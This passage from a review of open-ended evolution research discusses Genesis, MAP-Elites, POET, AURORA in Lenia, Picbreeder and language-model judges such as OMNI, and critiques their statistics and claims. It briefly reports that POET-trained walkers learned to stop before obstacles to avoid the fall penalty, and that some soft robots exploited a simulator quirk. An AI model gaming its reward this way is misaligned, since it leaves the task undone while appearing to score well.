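The two criteria keep the mazes and agents compatible. A maze that no agent can solve leaves no descendants, so the mazes cannot become too difficult for every agent. Easy mazes pass as well as hard ones, however, so the criterion alone does not favour complexity. Some of the growth in complexity may have come from starting near a lower limit, as with the melodies that grew longer. POET, a later system, also evolves problems together with agents that solve them, but lets agents compete on each problem.

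*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It describes AC/DC, a method that evolves models and tasks together and creates new models by merging existing ones. One filter removes models that write gibberish, and another removes tasks that no model in the population can solve. The paper credits the approach to Brant and Stanley. It explains that without the first filter, a broken model could come to dominate the population if its random characters happened to match the right answers. Correct answers must therefore bring some advantage in AC/DC, so its minimal criteria supplement a score rather than replace it.

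### Genesis

Chromaria had no fitness score once its main phase began. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) started with a score, gradually removed it and checked whether the population kept evolving. The short, single-author paper appeared in July 2026.

Agents in Genesis have genomes of varying length, and longer genomes need more upkeep. The main part of the upkeep is 0.005 × (length)<sup>1.5</sup>, which comes to 5 for a genome of 100 units and 40 for a genome of 400 units. Hard limits on resources also restrict which agents can survive.

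Two further mechanisms help sustain the population. A regulator adjusts how severe the constraints are to try to keep between 70 and 90 per cent of the agents viable. An "artificial immune system" stores representative genomes in an archive. It cuts back any lineage that becomes dominant and returns archived genomes to the population when novelty falls below a set minimum.

Sharma did 12 runs of 10,000 generations, each with a population of 512. A run counted as sustained if a median of at least 10% of genome changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs met this standard after the external score was gone.

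Twelve runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The paper gives a 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval, a standard range for a proportion, of 30.2 to 82.5 per cent. For 7 successes in 12, the Wilson formula gives about 32 to 81 per cent. An earlier online account by Sharma gave a much narrower range of 41.2 to 75 per cent for the same result. The correct interval is still wide, so the method might succeed a third of the time or four-fifths of the time. The discrepancy suggests that the paper's other statistics need checking.

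Genesis did significantly better than random search, fixed constraints, novelty search and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best individual of each kind. Removing either the regulator or the immune system raised the failure rate from about 42 per cent to over 90 per cent, although Sharma had not yet calculated confidence intervals for these rates. If the rates are accurate, activity rarely continued unless something outside the population kept intervening.

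Sharma's online account describes three ways in which populations failed. In some, there was a great deal of mutation and genomes kept growing without becoming better organised. In others, a single lineage took over. In the rest, mutations accumulated but made no difference that selection could act on, so the population drifted. The account gives a percentage for each kind of failure, but these are multiples of one-seventh and only five of the 12 runs failed, so they must include failures from other runs or contain a mistake.

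Even the successful runs were not open-ended by Sharma's stricter standard, which requires the complexity of the agents' expressed form to keep rising. Sharma estimates this complexity by how hard a description of the form is to compress. In every successful run, the estimate levelled off between 140 and 155, although the populations kept changing.

### A test of agents that change their surroundings

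Sharma suspected that complexity levelled off because agents could not alter their environment. Biologists call such alteration niche construction, as when beavers build dams. In a second version of Genesis, agents could release a chemical into the surrounding three-by-three block of cells. The chemical decayed so slowly that it outlasted the agents, so later generations could in principle respond to it.

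Releasing the chemical used energy, which might itself affect evolution. Sharma therefore added a sham condition, in which agents used the same amount of energy but no chemical appeared. Each condition had ten runs of 50,000 generations.

| Measure, average of ten runs | Real chemical | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of chemical | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Complexity of the agents' sequences of actions | 0.068 | 0.068 |
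| Complexity of expressed form | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The chemical built up as intended, but the agents behaved no differently. Sharma concludes that changing the environment is not enough to produce open-ended growth.

The sham control is useful because a simple comparison with agents that could not release anything would have mixed up the effect of the chemical with the burden of releasing it. But the experiment cannot show whether niche construction would help agents get past the plateau, because complexity of form was zero in both conditions, compared with 140 to 155 in the first experiment.

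The result is also compatible with Soros and Stanley's conditions, the second of which requires new opportunities to reproduce. In Chromaria, a planted body, which other creatures can sense, immediately changes where they can pass the test. The chemical in Genesis changed the surroundings without changing what the agents did. Because the agents could not use that change, it gave them no new opportunities to reproduce.

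Sharma then added speciation as in NEAT, which groups similar genomes so that a new structure has time to develop before it competes with the whole population. In early runs, the real and sham conditions differed in genome size and number of species. These runs used only two random starting points and lasted 500 generations each, which is too short to apply the standard for sustained activity, since it counts changes that last more than 500 generations. Sharma presents the runs as preliminary.

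### Whether Genesis is free of fitness

Genesis still ranks its agents, although Sharma writes of "complete fitness removal". It no longer gives them a single overall score, but it selects survivors by Pareto dominance on three measures: energy efficiency, success in acquiring resources and stability of interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

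Suppose agent A has values of 6, 5 and 4 on the three measures, agent B has 5, 5 and 3, and agent C has 2, 9 and 1. A dominates B, so A has priority for survival. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is more efficient and more stable while C acquires more resources. With Pareto dominance, the designer doesn't have to decide how much efficiency is worth in terms of resources. But the method still favours agents that do better on measures the designer chose, and B loses its place because A scores higher, even if B can live within the constraints.

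Sharma says that the mechanisms regulate viability and diversity and do not reward performance. This is a good description of the resource limits, but efficiency and success in acquiring resources are measures of performance in the ordinary sense. In this respect Genesis is more competitive than Chromaria, where a creature that passes the test cannot lose its turn to one that did better on it.

When novelty runs low, the program brings back earlier genomes from the archive, including some from lineages that may have died out through selection or chance. This adds diversity that the population did not maintain on its own. It may also inflate the measure of sustained activity, because a change to a genome can last longer if the program saves and restores it. Sharma's failure rates without the archive show that it matters, but they do not separate its effect on evolution from any effect on the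 measurement.

Sharma now suspects that a world with fixed physical laws may be unable to support open-ended evolution. The next version of Genesis would let the laws evolve across 100 worlds, which would differ in how quickly substances spread and decay and in how much energy enters. Worlds would reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain, so complexity would be a fitness function for whole worlds instead of for the agents in them.

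## MAP-Elites and POET, where competition stays within a niche

Genesis compares all its agents on the same three measures. A quality-diversity algorithm also scores individuals, but it compares each one only with others of the same kind, or niche, and keeps the best one found in each niche. An individual that does well in one niche therefore doesn't displace those in another.

### A grid with a hundred winners

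Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, one of the main algorithms of this type. Suppose a designer wants fast robots of many different builds. The designer chooses two features, height and weight, and divides each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The program places some random robots in their cells and then repeats four steps:

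1. It picks an occupied cell at random and copies the robot there, called an elite.
2. It mutates the copy.
3. It measures the new robot's height, weight and speed.
4. It puts the new robot in the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or the occupant is slower. Otherwise it discards the new robot.

Four new robots in a row might fare like this:

| Cell (height range, weight range) | Speed of new robot | Speed of occupant | Result |
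|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 0.5 | none | fills the cell |
| 4, 7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | replaces the occupant |
| 4, 7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | discarded |
| 9, 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | replaces the occupant |

The last robot is much slower than the one discarded just before it, but it was kept because it only had to beat other robots of the same build.

Once all 100 cells are full, no new kind can appear, because every new robot within the height and weight ranges belongs in an occupied cell. If the first robot with wings were slower than the legged robot in its cell, the program would discard it, however useful wings might have become later. Because only a faster robot can replace an occupant, the sum of the 100 speeds never falls, and there is no drift among equally fast variants within a cell. If every cell comes to hold the fastest robot possible for its build, the grid never changes again.

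Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites, by definition, cannot show open-ended evolution. Nature creates niches as well as filling them, but MAP-Elites cannot add types of cell that were missing from the original grid.

### Soft robots and their ancestors

In one of the original experiments, Mouret and Clune evolved simulated robots made of soft blocks. Each robot fit in a space of 10 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each block could be empty, stiff "bone", soft tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. Quality was the distance a robot covered in ten simulated seconds. The two features were the share of the space that the robot filled and the share of bone. Each was divided into 128 intervals, which gave a grid of 16,384 cells.

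Earlier attempts to evolve such robots seldom produced any with much bone, and most robots in a single run looked alike. MAP-Elites produced a wide range of robots in each run. Among those filling about three-quarters of the space, one series changed gradually from a fast, flexible two-legged robot resembling a rabbit to a slow one resembling a turtle with a heavy shell. The grid also contained an unexpected strip of fast robots, each only one block thick, which did well because of a quirk in the simulator.

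Mouret and Clune compared eight runs of MAP-Elites with seven runs of an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for distance and five runs of one that also rewarded diversity, giving each run the same number of tests. MAP-Elites filled significantly more cells and had higher average quality over the whole grid, but its best robot was not significantly better than the best from the other methods. Counting only the cells each method filled, MAP-Elites' results were further from the best known for each cell, probably because it had spread its tests over far more cells. Mouret and Clune describe the data as preliminary, and some runs had not finished.

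Keeping different kinds also helped the search find good solutions. In a second experiment, small neural networks had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and the features were connection cost and modularity. Most elites had a parent from a nearby region of the grid, but over many generations their ancestry crossed many regions, so a network of one kind could lead to a very different kind.

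Mouret and Clune traced four randomly chosen elites back to the start, and all four descended from the same random network. Four elites are a small sample, but they illustrate that niches preserve each kind of individual without protecting any particular line of descent. Every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent, so a lineage that holds 20 of 100 cells produces about 20 per cent of the offspring, and more as it wins further cells. One lineage can therefore take over the whole grid while every cell stays full.

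### Local competition without a grid

In 2011, Lehman and Stanley combined novelty with competition between similar individuals in a method called novelty search with local competition. They used it to evolve virtual creatures, which are simulated bodies that have to move. As Mouret and Clune describe it, the method gives each creature a novelty score, based on its distance to its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour space, and a second score for how well it performs relative to those neighbours.

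Suppose each creature is compared with three neighbours instead of 15. A heavy creature that travels 4 metres does well if its neighbours travel 2, 3 and 3 metres, while a light creature that travels 9 metres does badly if its neighbours travel 10, 11 and 12. According to Mouret and Clune, a single run produced many different types of capable creature, whereas earlier algorithms usually needed a separate run for each type.

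The competition is less local than the name suggests, because the program ranks the relative scores across the entire population. A creature slightly ahead of its neighbours can therefore lose offspring to one far ahead of a different set of neighbours. In MAP-Elites, a creature that beats the current occupant of its cell by any margin replaces it.

On the retina task, MAP-Elites did significantly better than local competition on all four of Mouret and Clune's measures. Local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling, and Mouret and Clune could not explain why. However, three of the four measures depend on the cells of a grid that MAP-Elites, unlike local competition, was designed to fill.

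### Courses that evolve with their walkers

MAP-Elites starts with all its niches in place. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described a system that creates niches as it runs. Each niche is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network that learns to control the walker there. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three tasks:

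1. Each network practises on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly altered versions and shifts the network towards those that scored higher.
2. At intervals, courses whose networks score at least 200 produce mutated copies, for example with higher stumps or wider gaps. A new course has to be neither too hard nor too easy, which means that the network paired with it must score between 50 and 300. Novel courses have priority, and the oldest make way when there are too many.
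3. At intervals, the program tries the networks on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after a little training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

POET adds competition to the approach Brant and Stanley used with mazes and maze solvers, in which an agent gained nothing by getting better at a maze it had already solved. Unlike their system, POET can keep a course that no walker can solve yet, if the walkers seem likely to learn it. It accepts a new course only if walkers' scores on it fall between a lower and an upper limit, but it also ranks new courses by novelty and the networks that control the walkers by their scores.

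The transfers sometimes helped in unexpected ways. In one run, the walker on flat ground moved without fully standing up, and no obstacle there forced it to stand. A new course with small stumps inherited this network, and the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the improved network back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and eventually scored 349. The crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

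### Whether the hard courses needed POET

To test whether evolving the courses mattered, Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on courses that POET had solved, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged hills and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling.

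Another test used a gradual curriculum, which began on flat ground and made the obstacles larger step by step until they matched the target course. It often succeeded on the easiest class of target courses but fell well short on the two harder classes. Without transfers, POET neither created nor solved any course in the hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, so the test could not reveal courses on which direct training would have done better. The curriculum also received only as much computation as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, including transfers, excluding what it had used on the many other courses in the same run. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot reliably reach a target chosen in advance. The experiment with transfers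 switched off is stronger evidence that the variety of courses helped, because it changed only one part of the system.

### Counting new courses

The 2019 version of POET could vary only a few types of obstacle, each up to a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with landscapes generated by small evolving networks, which can in principle produce ground of any shape. It also changed the test for a new course, so that two courses now count as different if the walkers rank in a different order on each.

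Suppose five walkers, A to E, finish in that order on flat ground. The program gives them values from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst. E always keeps one leg raised, which is a slow way to walk on the flat but an advantage on stumps, so on a stumpy course the order is E, A, B, C, D:

| Walker | Flat ground | Stumps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
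| C | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The distance between the two courses is the square root of the summed squares of the differences, √(4 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>), or about 1.12. A third course that produced the same ranking as flat ground would be at a distance of 0 from it, however different the two looked. This measure needs no description of stumps or gaps, so a designer could use it for other kinds of task. But it makes novelty depend on performance, because a change to a course counts only if it alters the ranking.

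To measure whether innovation continued, Wang and colleagues counted the novel courses the system had created and solved, a metric they call ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the networks from the run so far, including those no longer in use, and if some network eventually solves it. Testing against old networks prevents the system from raising its count by returning to courses they could already handle easily.

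Wang and colleagues compared five runs of each version. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, when it had used up the variety its obstacles allowed. The enhanced version's count rose almost in a straight line until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, although it slowed slightly after 30,000. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn.

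They repeated the comparison with direct training, using two learning algorithms and 15 courses from early, middle and late in the runs. Both algorithms could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, even with a gradual curriculum. The same caution applies, since POET had again solved all the courses.

Although the process was still going after sixty thousand iterations, Wang and colleagues expect that it would eventually stop, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many kinds of ground and would run out of passable new courses. They attribute this limit to the simple world and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded, but nobody can test that claim in a world with a limited supply of passable courses. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, add that such systems usually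 learn to handle variation within one family of environments. In their view, POET's agents can reuse a skill in a similar situation but do not break it down into parts that they could recombine for a very different one.

### Letting the program choose the features

Other researchers kept the niches but stopped defining the features by hand because, as in novelty search, any difference the features leave out has no effect on the search. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) tests AURORA on three simulated robot tasks. AURORA learns the features from raw data, such as camera images or the whole path of an object the robot pushes.

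AURORA trains a network to compress this data into a few numbers, from which a second network can reconstruct the original. These numbers are the features. The program searches for a while, retrains the network on the individuals it has collected, and recalculates their features. Two individuals that counted as alike before may then count as different, or the reverse. To enter the collection, a new individual must still be novel or score well enough on a fitness function.

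Grillotti and Cully found that AURORA's collections were about as good and varied as those based on hand-written features, and contained behaviour that was new in more respects. A later comparison, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), found that learning the features reduced performance very little compared with MAP-Elites.

A flexible archive with a fixed number of cells can admit new kinds of behaviour only by merging old ones. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) used an archive whose cells move as behaviour spreads. Suppose behaviours are points on a line and the archive has four cells, centred at 1, 2, 5 and 9. A newcomer at 14 is 5 away from the nearest centre, while the centres at 1 and 2 are only 1 apart. The archive therefore creates a cell at 14 and drops one of those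 two, so it no longer separates the behaviours they represented. If behaviour kept spreading forever, each cell would have to cover an ever larger region.

### Searching Lenia for lifelike patterns

The cellular automaton Lenia can produce patterns that hold together and move around like simple organisms. Faldor and Cully (2024), in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, searched Lenia with MAP-Elites and AURORA. Each individual has 3,072 numbers that describe a starting pattern and 45 that set the rules by which it develops. They chose the features for MAP-Elites, such as colour or motion, while AURORA used a network to learn features from images of the pattern.

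They kept a fitness function because a search for diversity alone would probably find many patterns that quickly explode or evaporate. Their fitness functions reward basic characteristics of life, such as homeostasis (keeping a stable internal state). The maze without outer walls posed the same difficulty, but here a score rather than a wall excludes the easy ways of being different.

Faldor and Cully argue that AURORA comes closer to open-ended evolution than MAP-Elites because AURORA can keep finding new niches. They write that their evidence "suggests unbounded diversity", but do not claim theoretical open-endedness. AURORA's network receives only the 32 by 32 cells around the pattern's centre of mass, in a world of 128 by 128 cells, so a new structure outside that square would not count as a difference.

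Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, made diversity part of the fitness score itself. Working with AURORA and Faldor and Cully's software, they rated each pattern on three measures:

- distinctiveness, or how far its learned features are from the average;
- sparsity, or how few archived patterns have similar features;
- homeostasis, or how little its features change over time.

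They compared patterns by Pareto dominance, as in Genesis. Patterns that fewer archived patterns dominate rank higher. (The formula in the paper counts the patterns that an individual dominates, which would reverse the ranking, so it probably contains a slip.)

Lorantos and Spector compared this ranking with a score for homeostasis alone, in 50 trials of 2,500 generations each. The new ranking increased the variance of the final collection by 0.91 per cent and the average mass of its patterns by 0.73 per cent, and reduced their complexity by 1.06 per cent. Lorantos and Spector report that all three differences are statistically significant, but the differences are very small. One likely reason for their small size is that AURORA already maintained diversity in both conditions. Lorantos and Spector interpret the lower complexity as a sign of more modular structure, but they did not measure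 modularity separately. Since they compared only the final collections and left standard tests of open-endedness to future work, the experiment does not show whether either version would have kept producing novel patterns.

All these methods loosen part of the original grid but leave other choices with the designer:

| Method | What can change during a run | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|---|
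| MAP-Elites | the occupant of each cell | features, cells and measure of quality |
| Local competition | which neighbours an individual faces | features and measure of quality |
| POET, 2019 | the courses | obstacle types and maximum sizes, the walker's body, the reward |
| Enhanced POET | the courses, without a fixed list of obstacles | the walker's body, the reward, a world in which the task is to walk from left to right |
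| AURORA | features and niches | the data it learns from and the measure of quality |
| AURORA in Lenia | features, niches, starting patterns and 45 rule settings | world size, the remaining rules, the first pattern and the measures of fitness |

Every row includes some measure of quality, so these experiments cannot show what would happen to a varied population if nobody defined what it means to do well.

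### Programs that rewrite code

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use similar archives to improve computer code, with a language model making the changes. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs for problems whose solutions a computer can check. Momennejad and Raileanu describe its basic cycle as proposing, evaluating and selecting candidate programs. AlphaEvolve stores earlier programs in a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites, so that it can return to different approaches instead of always modifying the current best program.

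The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent that modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on programming benchmarks and adds working versions to an archive. Versions with high scores are more likely to become parents, but weaker ones can also be chosen because they may lead to better ones later. In the reported experiments, the system scored higher than a version without this open-ended exploration.

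Anne and colleagues' Digital Red Queen, the Core War experiment in which champions from separate runs came to behave more alike, also used a MAP-Elites archive within each round to preserve diversity. Diversity within a round did not prevent convergence between runs, because each round still searched for a program that could beat the earlier champions.

All three systems use their archives to find higher-scoring solutions. Like POET's transfers, they support the claim that keeping inferior or unusual versions can help a search reach better results, but they are not evidence that novelty continues without fitness. AlphaEvolve would give a low score to a program that failed its assigned task, even if the program did something nobody had foreseen.

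## Picbreeder and language-model judges, where taste decides

Visitors to Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The site had no preset measure of success, whereas in MAP-Elites and POET the designer decides in advance what it means to do well.

### How visitors bred pictures

A small neural network draws each picture. For every pixel, it takes the horizontal and vertical position and the distance from the centre, and outputs a brightness and sometimes a colour. Its nodes compute simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve is symmetrical about its middle, so if the network passes the horizontal position through one, everything it computes from the result alone is symmetrical from left to right.

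As Woolley and Stanley (2011) explain in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, visitors bred pictures in four steps:

1. The visitor starts from simple random pictures or from one that somebody else has published.
2. The site shows 15 pictures, and the visitor picks one or more as parents.
3. NEAT, the method used in the novelty search experiments, mutates the parents' networks. The site then shows the next 15 pictures, and the visitor chooses again.
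4. Once satisfied, the visitor publishes a picture, and others can branch from it.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surviving records cover 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry. One of the best-known pictures is a skull that took 74 generations. Its ancestors resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and none suggests a skull. The visitors who bred this lineage chose each picture for its own appeal. Earle and colleagues also trace a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

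### What did the selecting

Visitors to Picbreeder selected pictures according to their own preferences. This is still selection in Lewontin's sense, because a picture's looks affect how many descendants it leaves. But the visitors had no common goal, and a visitor's own goal could change. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give the example of someone who is breeding an egg, sees a mutant that looks like a teapot, and starts breeding teapots instead. Tastes also varied, and one prolific user kept to basic shapes and straight lines while others favoured insects or faces.

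Picbreeder's archive made competition milder than in most of the systems described so far. A published picture stayed available, so one that nobody liked at first could still become a parent later. Pictures competed for attention, however, because the home page featured the top-rated and most branched ones, although it also showed a random selection.

The visitors' taste may also have favoured evolvability. If all 15 mutants of an attractive picture are garbled, the visitor has nothing to choose from, whereas recognisable and varied offspring give the lineage many ways to continue. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga and others, which found that Picbreeder's networks resisted harmful mutations and could vary in ways people liked. In Lehman and Stanley's drift simulations, by contrast, nothing made the variation useful to anyone.

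Eight years of records show thousands of people finding new images to breed on Picbreeder without a common objective. Kumar and colleagues write that Picbreeder could generate novel images indefinitely, but the records cannot establish that.

### Turning the pictures into targets

Woolley and Stanley took six pictures that Picbreeder had already produced and made them objectives for automated runs of NEAT, using the site's own network and mutation code. The fitness function compared each candidate with its target by the brightness of every pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. They did 20 runs per target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of 15.

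| Target | Generations in Picbreeder | Successful runs, out of 20 | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

The skull's lineage took 74 generations of 15 pictures each, or 1,110 pictures. Each automated run examined 4.5 million pictures without finding the skull.

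The cause is deception, as in the hard maze. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so selecting for resemblance eliminates them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would do even worse, because it would penalise those ancestors more heavily. To check that the fitness function worked at all, they supplied the correct wiring for the simple pattern and left only five connection weights to evolve, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

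The comparison is uneven, however, because the automated search had to find the skull, while visitors could stop at any picture that interested them. The skull is just one of thousands of pictures that visitors stopped at. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to re-evolve it on purpose. They care that Picbreeder consistently produced interesting pictures, whichever ones they were. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance is a bad guide to such pictures, but it does not show that visitors would be better at reaching a chosen target.

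The successful runs also produced larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley explain that the fitness function rewards any small patch that improves the match, so the search adds one piece after another instead of finding a structure that governs the whole picture. Run length may also have contributed, since NEAT adds structure over time and these runs took hundreds or thousands of times as many generations as the originals.

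### Two networks that draw the same skull

Evolution towards a target failed to reproduce the skull, but gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, succeeded. It repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kumar and colleagues took the architecture of the skull's network, gave it new random weights and trained it to output the same picture. The copy looks identical to the original.

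The two networks differ internally. Each node produces a value for every pixel, so those values can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and particular nodes correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar contrast for a Picbreeder butterfly.

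Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened the skull's mouth and changing another made it wink, but the picture remained a skull. In the copy, every change produced meaningless distortion. They say the original comes close to a "unified factored representation", which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the copy's representation "fractured" and "entangled". A small change to a network like the original can produce another plausible face, so it's a better starting point for further evolution.

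They present this as a position paper, with three pictures as examples, and do not claim that gradient descent must always fracture a network. They suspect that large language models have the same defect. They report, for example, that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but gave a wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese every time. They concede that such signs can disappear in larger models, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

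Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce partly organised networks under narrow conditions. When they kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its weights and retrained it, some nodes showed left-right symmetry. They also trained a densely connected network and repeatedly removed nodes that duplicated others in the same layer, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. The result was better organised than networks that three standard pruning methods had reduced to the same size. The best number of layers was different for each picture. However, training never recovered a structure as clean as the original.

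Do and colleagues measured organisation as the share of a network's weights they could alter while a vision-language model still recognised the object in the picture. Weights that barely affect the picture also count towards this share, so the score may overstate how well organised the network is.

The results suggest that the visitors' choices had their effect partly by shaping the networks' wiring. NEAT alone does not explain the compact networks, because Woolley and Stanley also used NEAT and got bloated ones.

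Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this kind of organisation helps a network keep what it has learned. Suppose a network draws a V-shaped curve, and a single weight sets the slope of both arms. Training the network on the right arm alone to make it steeper also makes the left arm steeper, and training the right arm back restores both. Lehman and Stanley ran many of these cycles and measured the error on the part they never trained. Organised networks, including some from Picbreeder, forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones. But training could break even an organised network if the new slope was too far from the old one.

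### Replacing the visitors with a model

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with a vision-language model in place of the human visitors. Most tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model sees 100 pictures from the archive and either branches from one of them or starts from scratch. It then chooses parents for 20 generations and publishes a picture with a title. Other copies of the model rate published pictures from 1 to 5. The instructions describe the site but set no explicit objective.

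Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions. Earle and colleagues measured how well the archive covered 1,824 everyday objects and how widely its pictures spread, both in appearance and in the captions that a model wrote for them. They also ran a version in which chance made every choice. Higher values are better:

| Who chose | Everyday objects | Visual variety | Caption variety |
|---|---|---|---|
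| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Compared with chance, the model made the pictures more recognisable but hardly more varied. It published dozens of near-copies, such as fox-like and fishbone-like shapes, and kept branching from the same few pictures. Adding random selections made the pictures more varied but less refined.

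The personalities were short descriptions written by a language model. One described a search for the dry red of terracotta clay. With ten personalities, each tended to settle in its own part of the archive, and the terracotta one published many nearly identical red swatches. With 1,000, a personality would rarely find its own kind of picture among the 100 on offer, so it would have to branch from one it would not otherwise have chosen. Earle and colleagues suggest that this constraint might help recover the bold leaps of human visitors. If so, Picbreeder succeeded partly because people with different tastes built on each other's work, and not only because individuals had good taste.

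Earle and colleagues designed these measures to capture what they admired in the human archive, so the human lead is partly built into the measures. No people judged the results.

### Why novelty is not enough

With 1,000 personalities, the model's archive scored higher than the human one on caption variety. But 10 to 20 per cent of its pictures were dense patterns that nobody could interpret, which almost never appeared in the other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that such a picture could fit many different descriptions, so the measure of novelty was rewarding something close to noise.

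Momennejad and Raileanu call this confusion of noise with novelty the "noisy TV" problem. A television showing static never repeats a picture, so a program that seeks only novelty could watch it forever. Hughes and colleagues address the problem in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, where they define a system as open-ended for an observer if its outputs stay both novel to and learnable by that observer.

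Suppose a computer plays sixteen-note melodies, drawing each note at random from twelve pitches. A listener who has heard a million of these melodies has the same one-in-twelve chance of guessing the next note as someone who has heard none. The melodies are new, but the listener can learn nothing from them. If the computer instead plays the same scale over and over, the listener learns it easily but soon hears nothing new. To count as open-ended, the computer would have to keep playing music that the listener could not yet predict but could come to understand by listening.

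The definition depends on the observer. An encrypted message is noise to most people but learnable for someone with the key. Momennejad and Raileanu mention a recent measure, "epiplexity", meant to make this precise by separating unpredictable noise from the structure that an observer with limited resources can extract.

Learnability rules out noise, but a learnable task can still be dull. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways.

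### OMNI and its successors

Zhang and colleagues reject hand-written formulas for interest because a search tends to exploit them. Instead, they use a language model, on the ground that people's writing records what people find interesting. In one experiment, an agent learns tasks in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft:

1. The program compares the agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. A large difference means that the agent is currently learning or forgetting the task, and gives the task more weight.
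2. The language model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and predicts which of the others people would find interesting.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. The program draws tasks for practice in proportion to their weights, and the agent trains on them.

If three tasks have equal weights after step 1, each has a one-in-three chance of coming up. If the model then marks two of them as boring, the third comes up about 99.8 per cent of the time.

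The Crafter test mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. A random draw would pick an interesting task only 1.3 per cent of the time. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone steers the agent away from those it cannot yet learn, but the agent can still spend time on boring ones. Zhang and colleagues report that OMNI did better than both methods. The learning-progress method is OMNI without the judge, so the comparison is evidence that the judge helps.

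However, the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and they made the boring ones by changing the numbers in the interesting ones. The test therefore shows that a language model can recognise a distinction people have already drawn, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would recognise a new kind of interesting task.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a version in which a language model also invents the tasks. The model cannot take in the whole archive at once, so it works from a small batch of related tasks. The program then retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and a language model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The paper likens this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature.

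### A formula in place of the judge

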